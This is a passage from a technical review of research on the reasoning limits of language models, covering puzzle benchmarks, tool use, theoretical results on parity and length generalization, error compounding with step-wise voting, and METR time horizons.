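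In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long outputs by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. Success still fell as they added discs, and the model broke down at around eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs, although Sikka and Sikka call it obvious that several models together can do more than one. The pair often moved the same discs back and forth without making an illegal move. A later system of language models completed the million-move, 20-disc puzzle by voting on each small step, so these failures aren't a fixed limit.

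The second objection, about River Crossing, is correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved only for five pairs or fewer, and Shojaee and colleagues had tested larger numbers with the same boat. They dropped those sizes in the revision, but replied that the models they tested already failed at three pairs, a solvable case. That is a fair defence of the result for those models, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, so not all reasoning models fail that early.

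Gemini also solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this is less impressive than the size suggests. One pair can row the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is ever away from their own agent. This takes 197 crossings but no search. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for the model.

The remaining complaint was that the models had no tools. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to study reasoning, and compared tool use to a student wanting software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. That is a good reason to leave tools out, but it means the results can't show what a system with tools can do. They also ask how a model that can't reliably perform sequential steps could be expected to write complex code. Later tests provide a direct answer for at least one of their own puzzles.

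### The same models with a Python interpreter

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave Apple's puzzles to two pairs of models, each pair made up of a reasoning version and a plain version. They compared direct answers with three kinds of help. In the first, the model wrote a Python program and a computer ran it. In the second, the model wrote a program and then worked through it in text. In the third, the model had a scratchpad, an external memory where it could save notes and continue its answer over up to five turns. The researchers ran five attempts at each puzzle size.

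| DeepSeek-R1, solved out of 5 | Size 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, direct answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi, model works through its own program | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi, scratchpad | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi, computer runs the program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World, direct answer | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World, model works through its own program | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
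| Blocks World, scratchpad | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Blocks World, computer runs the program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four models solved Hanoi at every size when a computer ran their programs, and none solved nine discs in any other way. A model that can't write out 511 correct moves can still write a program that produces 8,191 of them. Hanoi programs are common in textbooks, so this shows only that the models could recall or write a familiar program, not that they could devise a new one. The scratchpad helped a lot with Blocks World but not with Hanoi, so extra memory is not enough when the errors come from individual steps.

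Even with Python, the plain models usually failed at Blocks World: DeepSeek-V3 solved it in one of five attempts at every size, and Qwen 3 in two of five. Without tools, they had solved the three-block puzzle in four and five of five attempts, respectively. The scores with Python were probably constant because each program was either right for all sizes or wrong for all of them. Using Python spared these models the errors that grow with the puzzle but introduced programming errors, which lowered their scores even on the easiest cases.

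Two of Song and colleagues' other results need caution. They report that DeepSeek-R1, using Python, solved River Crossing in four of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs. But they also say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and the puzzle has no solution for seven or more pairs when the boat holds three. Either they used a larger boat than they report or their checker accepted illegal solutions. In Checker Jumping, no model succeeded at any size with any tool, which they take as a sign that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach. But with three checkers of each colour, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, which a short program can search almost instantly. A fault in the programs, the prompts or the grading is a more likely explanation.

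The kind of tool also matters. Su and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that made one Hanoi move per call, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The tool kept track of the discs, but the model still had to choose every move. Accuracy collapsed on smaller puzzles with the tool than without it, because the models kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning largely follows high-probability patterns, which supports Apple's reading, but single runs of two models on one puzzle are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

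The results in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) are also mixed. The paper tested two models in a deduction game, with and without a table of the possibilities still open. In one place it reports that both models made fewer incorrect deductions with the table, but elsewhere it says that GPT-4o-mini made them at a similar rate with and without it. In games where only some players had the table, a few such players were enough to bring the group's accuracy close to that of a group in which everyone had it.

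*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined whether models use what their tools return when they answer questions about images. Across six models and five benchmarks, the models often called a tool and then ignored the result, or used the result but planned their calls badly. Most of the gain came from the minority of cases in which they planned their calls well and used the results, so a higher average score with tools doesn't show that the tools helped in a typical case. *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (2026) adds that extra calls usually take more time and money, and that smaller models may struggle to manage a sequence of them.

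### Hard problems and wrong programs

A tool call passes the work to a machine that has its own limits. The Held–Karp method is impractical for a 60-city tour whether a language model or a person writes the program. A better solver may finish quickly, but the model has to identify an existing one or devise a new one.

A computer also runs a wrong program exactly as written. In the cups program above, the line "1 3" means that the cups in positions 1 and 3 change places. Someone else might use the same line to mean that *balls* 1 and 3 change places, wherever they are. After the swaps "1 3" and "3 5", the program puts ball 1 in position 5. If the numbers stand for balls, the correct answer is position 3, because the second swap involves only balls 3 and 5. The program would still answer 5 without any warning, and that answer would look as precise as a correct one.

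A test on two swaps would catch this mistake if whoever wrote it knew which meaning was intended. Even with an exact written specification, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program meets it on every input, for essentially the same reason that the halting problem is undecidable.

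## What a network can represent and what a trained model does reliably

A model has to write the right program to solve a problem with a tool, and it needs weights that carry out the right method to solve it without a tool. A proof that such weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Conversely, a trained network can do well on inputs of ordinary length even if no fixed network solves the problem at every length.

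The best-studied example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is within the TC0 bound, but it is hard for a transformer because flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the network can't ignore any part of the input.

### Hahn's limit

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved a limit on parity for each of two models of attention. Under hard attention, which Amiri and colleagues also assume, each head takes information from only one position. For any such transformer, we can fix 1 percent of the bits of a long string so that the output depends on only a few of the others, no matter how long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit then changes the parity but not the output.

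Real models use soft attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. If the attention scores are bounded, the weight on each position is at most a constant divided by the string length $n$. Flipping one bit therefore changes the network's final vector by only $O(1/n)$, and as the string gets longer, the probability the network assigns to each answer approaches 50 percent.

The limit for soft attention applies to a network's confidence and doesn't rule out perfect accuracy. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1 percent is always right if the software picks the likelier answer. Hahn's abstract says that self-attention "cannot model" languages like parity, which is easy to read as a claim about accuracy. Hahn explains that proving limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, and warns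 that the results may not limit real systems, whose inputs have a bounded length.

### Weights that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes parity correctly at every length. Let $k$ be the number of ones and $n$ the number of positions, including a start token at position 0. The network works in three steps:

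1. The first layer gives every position equal attention, so it computes the average $k/n$. It also gets $1/n$, because exactly one position holds the start token.
2. A feed-forward step compares each position number $i$ with $k$ by computing
$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)\big],$$
which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd.

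The string 10110 has three ones, so $k$ is 3 and the network marks position 3. That position is odd, so the number of ones is odd. The network uses the position numbers only as a list of odd and even numbers, so the bit at position 3 has no special role.

When $n$ is even, the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is any positive constant, and the network gives "odd" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With a thousand positions, the right answer gets a probability of at most 0.5000005. The network is always right but hardly ever confident, just as Hahn's bound requires. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, can in theory make the confidence as high as we like. Real software adds a small constant to this step to avoid dividing by zero, and the confidence then falls with length again.

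Chiang and Cholak ran their network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors. They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, starting from random weights. None learned parity, whatever settings they tried.

To see why, they changed one weight in their own solution, the one that multiplies the average $k/n$ and has to equal exactly 1. If a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network marks position 501 and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004 it marks position 502 and is right again. Training adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error, but here the error rises and falls so quickly as this weight changes that its slope is a poor guide to the solution.

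### Why training avoids such solutions

The problem is not specific to this network's design. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that every transformer that computes parity is fragile on long inputs. That includes the three-layer construction in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025).

Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. It is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt{n}$ for majority, and 1 for the task of reporting the first bit. Let $T_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ that outputs $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\Delta$ be a random change to the weights of size $\rho$. If the network is wide enough compared with its depth, then

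$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n$ is the average sensitivity of the function the network computes, $L$ the number of layers and $d$ the width. For parity and a wide network, the right-hand side is close to 1. A mean squared change of 1 is what we would get if the small change to the weights turned every output into 0, which says nothing about the answer. For majority, $\sqrt{n}/n$ tends to zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

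The solutions to parity are therefore isolated points, and almost any nearby setting of the weights fails on long enough strings. A network that learned parity from short strings would need to find an exact solution to get all longer ones right. The result is asymptotic and doesn't give the length at which a given error in the weights starts to cause wrong answers.

Hahn and Rofin trained networks separately at each length from 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, while those for majority and two easier functions were far less fragile and changed little with length. Some runs failed to learn parity, and Hahn and Rofin discarded them, but others succeeded. In the 39 successful runs they studied at 25 bits, fragility rose sharply just as the error fell to zero. Transformers can therefore learn parity at a single short length, so the common statement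 that they can't learn it is too strong.

The theory also explains why written steps help with parity. The TC0 upper bound can't explain this, because parity is already in TC0. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the previous token and one more bit, so its sensitivity stays constant. When Hahn and Rofin trained networks this way, the learned solutions were robust even at around 300 bits.

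Hahn and Rofin list some limits of their theorem. It covers encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, while language models are usually decoders. It also describes where the good solutions lie, which doesn't fully determine whether training will reach one.

### Shortcuts that fit the training data

Besides working out constructions by hand, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking problems, using sequences of 100 steps. The network had to output the state after every step, all in a single pass. On every problem with a finite number of states, including the full five-object puzzle, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same length. The circuit ceiling on that puzzle concerns sequences of unlimited length, so it does not rule out this result at 100 steps.

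A 16-layer network can't process 100 swaps one at a time, so it must use what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a method that needs far fewer layers than there are steps. For parity, a natural shortcut is to count the ones and look up whether the count is odd. The lookup works only for counts that appeared in training.

A string of 100 fair random bits contains 70 or more ones only about four times in 100,000. If each bit is instead a one with probability 0.8, the typical count is 80, which will almost never have appeared in training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of ones in this way, even though they did not lengthen the strings. Accuracy was also lower for counts that were rare in training, as we would expect if the network had learned a lookup table.

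Longer strings also contain new counts, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length. A recurrent network, which needs to store only one bit, remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers that wrote out the state after each step and whose attention favoured recent tokens. A high score on inputs that resemble the training data therefore doesn't show which method a network has learned. A better test would vary both the length and the make-up of the inputs.

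### What predicts length generalization

On some tasks, transformers can handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. Counting follows the same rules at any length: start with the first number, add one each time, and stop at the second number.

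To say which tasks are like this, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, because the number of layers is fixed. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize in length when three conditions hold:

- One transformer can represent the solution at all lengths.
- The solution is simple, meaning that a short RASP-L program expresses it.
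- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

The first condition gives asymptotic theorems a practical use. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real model needs to work only up to some maximum length, but they find that asking whether one network can handle all lengths is still a good guide. If a task needs a different network for each length, training on short examples is unlikely to produce a method that works on long ones. Unlike Sikka and Sikka, they also use the time hierarchy theorem correctly, applying it only to functions that provably need on the order of $n^3$ steps *for each token*.

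A weakness of the conjecture is that a short program may exist that nobody has found. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), no RASP-L program is known for addition, parity or copying text with repeated tokens, and transformers generalize poorly on all three. The paper proposes a network that repeats a block of layers as many times as the problem needs. Zhou and colleagues got strong length generalization on parity and addition from an ordinary transformer by changing how they wrote the input and the intermediate steps, so the earlier failures didn't show that the design was incapable of either task.

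*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns part of the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner considers the transformers that get every input of length up to $n/2$ right, and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, with few layers, small weights and little attention between distant positions. If a single solution of a certain kind works at all lengths, then from some $n$ onwards the learner's choice is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying methods, and longer training inputs eventually rule out all the wrong ones.

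The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be, and real training doesn't search for the simplest perfect network. Still, Huang and colleagues report that the theory predicts success and failure in their experiments on a range of tasks. They connect the theory to C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. A C-RASP program for majority only has to check whether there are more ones than zeros. Parity can't be written in C-RASP, because no fixed set of comparisons can determine whether a count is odd for counts of every size.

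*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) identifies exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express and gives an algorithm for deciding whether a given regular language is one of them. For example, it compares strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The two sets look almost the same, but transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters behaved very differently on the two sets when tested on strings of up to 150. Earlier theories could not explain this difference.

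A problem's circuit complexity is a poor guide to length generalization. AC0, the class without majority gates, is weaker than TC0, yet C-RASP includes some problems outside AC0 and excludes some inside it.

| Task | Circuit class | Possible in C-RASP, so expected to generalize in length |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more ones than zeros? | TC0, outside AC0 | Yes |
| What is the current value of a variable that has been overwritten many times? | AC0 | No |
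| Is the number of ones odd? | TC0, outside AC0 | No |
| Where is the ball after many swaps of five cups? | NC1, believed to be outside TC0 | No |

The algebra in this work is proved, but its link to trained models is partly empirical. Huang and colleagues guarantee success on C-RASP tasks only for their idealised learner, and Yang and colleagues rely on experiments for their claim that real transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP.

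### Written reasoning beyond the training length

A transformer with suitable weights can track the five cups through any number of swaps if it writes out enough steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can learn such reasoning from short examples and continue it correctly on longer ones. They proved that if C-RASP, with some simple information about positions, can generate the written steps for a yes-or-no problem, the problem is in TC0. Under the learning theory of Huang and colleagues, written reasoning that is guaranteed to generalize to longer problems therefore can't solve yes-or-no problems outside TC0, which is also the limit for a single pass.

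The theorem holds only under certain conditions, so it doesn't prove that reasoning models in general are stuck in TC0. The set of tokens must stay the same as problems grow, the model must use standard ways of encoding positions, and the learner must be the idealised one. The predicted failure also depends on how far we extrapolate. By the paper's corollary, for a problem outside TC0 there is some rule for choosing the test length from the training length under which the learner fails infinitely often. That rule need not be doubling, and the corollary sets no limit on what a model can do within the lengths it was trained on.

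Two obstacles explain the result. One is finding the right place in a long input. After a model writes the arrangement of the cups following swap 700, it must locate swap 701 among many that look alike. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed many times, which is the second task in the table.

Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. To help the model find its place, they give every item in the input its own label, called a signpost, and repeat the labels in the working. To track changing values, the model writes down each change, such as "0 to 1", instead of the new value. If a variable starts at 0, its value is now 1 exactly when "0 to 1" has occurred more often than "1 to 0", so the model only needs to compare two counts. They prove that, with both remedies and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing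 machine and generalize to longer runs. The working grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

No real model has unlimited labels, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a model with room for $N$ tokens needs only $N/2$ labels, since each label takes up a token next to the item it marks. The labels also need training, so Kraus and colleagues start the numbering at a random point in each example.

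A model can compute parity by counting, without any labels. It alternates "even, odd, even, odd" until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes four words and ends on "odd". This method suits a transformer because the model never has to find a particular bit.

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on six-layer networks trained on inputs of up to 30 or 50 items. With the counting method, parity generalized well to twice the training length, while the ordinary written method failed. On the five-object puzzle, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved results further. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best three training runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs. The comparison between formats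 is still fair because the runs were chosen in the same way for each.

The ordinary method's failure on parity is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's finding that written steps make parity easy. They showed that the steps remove one obstacle, the fragile solutions. The model still has to find the next bit in a string longer than any it has seen. Liu and colleagues' transformers overcame this second obstacle as well, using attention that favoured recent tokens.

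Signposts also helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, when Kraus and colleagues added them to the prompt's worked examples. The models became more accurate at evaluating logical formulas and tracking five objects, with larger gains on longer problems. The tests went only up to length 30 and used fairly small models, so they don't show how much a leading reasoning model would gain.

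### Multiplication

Multiplying long numbers is a popular test of whether language models really reason, and Dziri and colleagues' *Faith and Fate* (2023) is an influential example. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper's hypothesis is that transformers solve tasks by "analogical pattern matching" and so fundamentally cannot learn systematic methods. The failures of trained models can't establish a claim that strong. Transformers trained from scratch had also shown little or no length generalization on addition, and one could have drawn the same conclusion there, but Zhou and colleagues' experiments overturned it just by changing the format.

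Multiplication is in TC0, so the circuit ceiling doesn't explain why models find it hard. Sensitivity offers a better explanation. Amiri and colleagues point out that the sensitivity of multiplication, like that of parity, grows in proportion to the length of the input. Consider

$$4{,}837 \times 7{,}258 = 35{,}106{,}946 .$$

The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Here it is 6, because $7 \times 8 = 56$. The first digit depends mostly on the leading digits, because anything from $4{,}800 \times 7{,}200$ to $4{,}900 \times 7{,}300$ starts with a 3. But the thousands digit, near the middle, depends on all eight input digits, and raising any one of them by 1 changes it from 6.

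| Digit raised by 1 | New product | Thousands digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35,106,946 | 6 |
| Last digit of the first number | 35,114,204 | 4 |
| First digit of the first number | 42,364,946 | 4 |
| Last digit of the second number | 35,111,783 | 1 |
| First digit of the second number | 39,943,946 | 3 |

We should therefore expect a model that answers in a single pass to do better on the outer digits than on the middle ones, and to get worse as the numbers get longer. Written steps should help a lot, because each step of the school method involves only a few digits.

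A multiplication score therefore needs a date, a number of digits and a description of the test conditions. When a model answers without written steps, the score mainly measures what it has learned to compute in a single pass. Allowing written steps or a Python interpreter changes the task, as with the 50-digit numbers. A new model that multiplies longer numbers than an old one does not refute any theorem, because the theorems never ruled out multiplication at those lengths. For the same reason, an old model's failure on five-digit numbers was not evidence of a mathematical limit on later models.

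### Turing completeness is not an ability

In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The same year, Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention can't compute parity. The two results are compatible because, as Hahn explains, Pérez and colleagues let the network run for an unlimited number of steps, while the length of the input limits the number of steps in Hahn's networks.

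Turing completeness means that, for some choice of weights, a language model could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. People sometimes cite this as evidence that language models can reason, but many simple systems have the same property. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is Turing-complete, yet it won't multiply two numbers unless someone works out a starting pattern that does so. In the usual proofs for transformers, a person likewise works out the weights.

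The weights in Chiang and Cholak's parity network compute parity correctly at every input length, but training didn't find them. A proof that suitable weights exist is therefore weak evidence of what a trained model will do. A proof of Turing completeness needs weights that do something far more complicated than parity, and nothing in it suggests that they would be easier to learn.

Kraus and colleagues come closer to a claim about ability, since they prove that a learner can learn a universal method from examples. But their learner is idealised, and someone has to provide correct written steps in the right format. They admit that those steps can be hard to specify for a real-world problem that doesn't obviously look like a Turing machine.

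The fact that a model isn't Turing-complete is weak evidence that it can't do a particular task. A model with a fixed prompt length and no external memory isn't Turing-complete, but neither is a laptop, which has finite memory and can still do a great deal of useful computing. To find out whether a model can do a task, we have to test it on that task, with inputs of the length and kind it will receive in use.

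## From an error rate per step to success on long tasks

A model that does well on short tasks can still fail on long ones, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, turned this into a general argument on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" refers to token-by-token generation. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, reproduces LeCun's wording. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

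$$(1-e)^n ,$$

which tends to zero as $n$ grows. LeCun wrote that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that the solution would be models that are not autoregressive.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions:

- Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely.
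- The error rate is the same at every step.
- Nothing ever repairs a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the result.

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Even if all three assumptions hold, the formula is not entirely bad news for language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps $H_s$ that a model can complete with probability $s$:

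$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)} .$$

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a model has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps. For the same chance of success, the number of steps rises to 693 at an error rate of 0.1 percent and 6,931 at 0.01 percent. Improving accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would hardly change the score on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

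The assumption about repair matters most when only the final result counts, as with a program that has to pass its tests. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$ at each step. In the long run it is on track with probability $r/(e+r)$. For $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 99 percent, however long the task is.

### Voting on each step

Without repair, a model with $e = 0.001$ completes 1,000 steps only 37 percent of the time. Now let it try each step three times, independently, and let the surrounding software keep the answer that at least two tries agree on. A step goes wrong only if two or more tries are wrong, which has probability

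$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6} .$$

| Tries per step | Error rate per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 37% | About $10^{-456}$ |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.7% | 4% |
| 5 | $10^{-8}$ | 99.999% | 99% |

The last column is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more economical rule for that puzzle. Their software keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

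$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^k} .$$

For $k = 3$ and $e = 0.001$, the error rate per step falls to about $10^{-9}$, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 99.9 percent. Each step takes barely more than three tries on average, because the software runs extra tries only when the first ones give different answers.

The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95 percent chance of success, a lead of three is enough for a million steps and a lead of five for a trillion. So even if training can't bring $e$ to zero, the chance of success doesn't have to tend to zero as tasks get longer. This requires that the model be right more often than wrong on every step and that its tries fail independently.

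### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose one step in 10,000 is a blind spot, which the model gets wrong on every try. Its overall error rate could still be 0.001, but voting could not raise its chance of completing 1,000 steps above $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 percent. A million-step task would contain about a hundred blind spots and would almost always fail. A task of 1,048,575 steps would have even odds of containing no blind spots only if they were as rare as one step in 1.5 million.

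Correlation between steps can have the opposite effect and raise the success rate. If nine runs in ten are free of errors and the tenth has an error rate of 1 percent per step, the average rate is again 0.001, but 90 percent of runs complete 1,000 steps, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. The average error rate therefore doesn't determine how often a long task succeeds, even when no mistake can be repaired.

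### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

When they answered without written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. A constant error rate would have had to be at least 4.5 percent from the start to produce the same result.

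The cause could be the growing length of the prompt or the mistakes it contained. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models stayed nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, but did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. For these models, a formula that uses the first-step error rate overestimates success on long tasks.

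By contrast, the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. When models could reason before answering and received all the words at once, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that summation is in the complexity class TC0, so in theory a model doesn't have to add the numbers one after another.

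Voting brought only marginal gains in their tests on Gemma3 12B. One likely reason is that all the attempts share the same history and weaknesses. Deleting older turns from the prompt helped more, which was possible because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. That isn't true of most work.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues took this idea to its limit by splitting the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, into 1,048,575 steps of one move each. At each step, separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, gave a move and the resulting position. The software passed an answer to the next step once it led by three votes, and the system made every move correctly. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same one-move-at-a-time method as a baseline, explains that errors can't accumulate through the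 context when each call sees only the current position.

The researchers supplied a great deal in advance:

- They divided the task into single moves.
- They put the strategy in every prompt. If the last move was not of the smallest disc, move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it alone.
- The software gave each call the previous move and the exact position of all the discs.

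No call therefore had to plan ahead, and a few lines of code could apply the same two rules. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to study how well models carry out a strategy separately from how well they find one. They could also compute the right answer to every step, which let them measure error rates and choose the number of votes before the full run.

The run also shows how correlated errors arise. If errors were independent, we would expect the first two votes to both be wrong on only one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long or badly formatted replies. Meyerson and colleagues had it discard such replies, because they tended to occur when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced double errors but didn't eliminate them.

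Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published examples of wrong answers the model read one list backwards. It treated disc 14 as the top disc on a peg where the top disc was actually disc 2, and put disc 13 on it. The right answer was still the most common in further samples, so voting worked. If the misreading had been more common than the right answer, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

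An earlier check had not detected this. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But if the model consistently gets one step in 100,000 wrong, a sample of that size would miss all such steps about nine times in ten, and a million-step task would contain about ten of these steps.

The paper suggests that such systems could solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies". Its evidence for tasks that nobody has divided up beforehand is much more modest. In a preliminary experiment, models split multiplication problems into parts themselves and voted on the parts. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

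### Time horizons on software tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures reliability on less uniform tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid human experts to do most of these tasks and timed them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure task length in human time, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents typically finish several times faster than people.

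A model's 50% and 80% horizons differ greatly. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives its 50% figure, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% figure.

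| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | About 4 h | About 4 |

Both horizons grew roughly tenfold in little more than a year, although the last row comes from a larger set of tasks than the others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. LeCun's formula leaves out the ability to recover from mistakes.

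We can also use the table to test the formula. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, the ratio would be $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8$, or 3.1, for every model. All four ratios are higher, so models fail on some short tasks and succeed on some much longer ones. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failure therefore depends largely on the task, and running the agent again would help only with the mixed third.

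### The longest measurements

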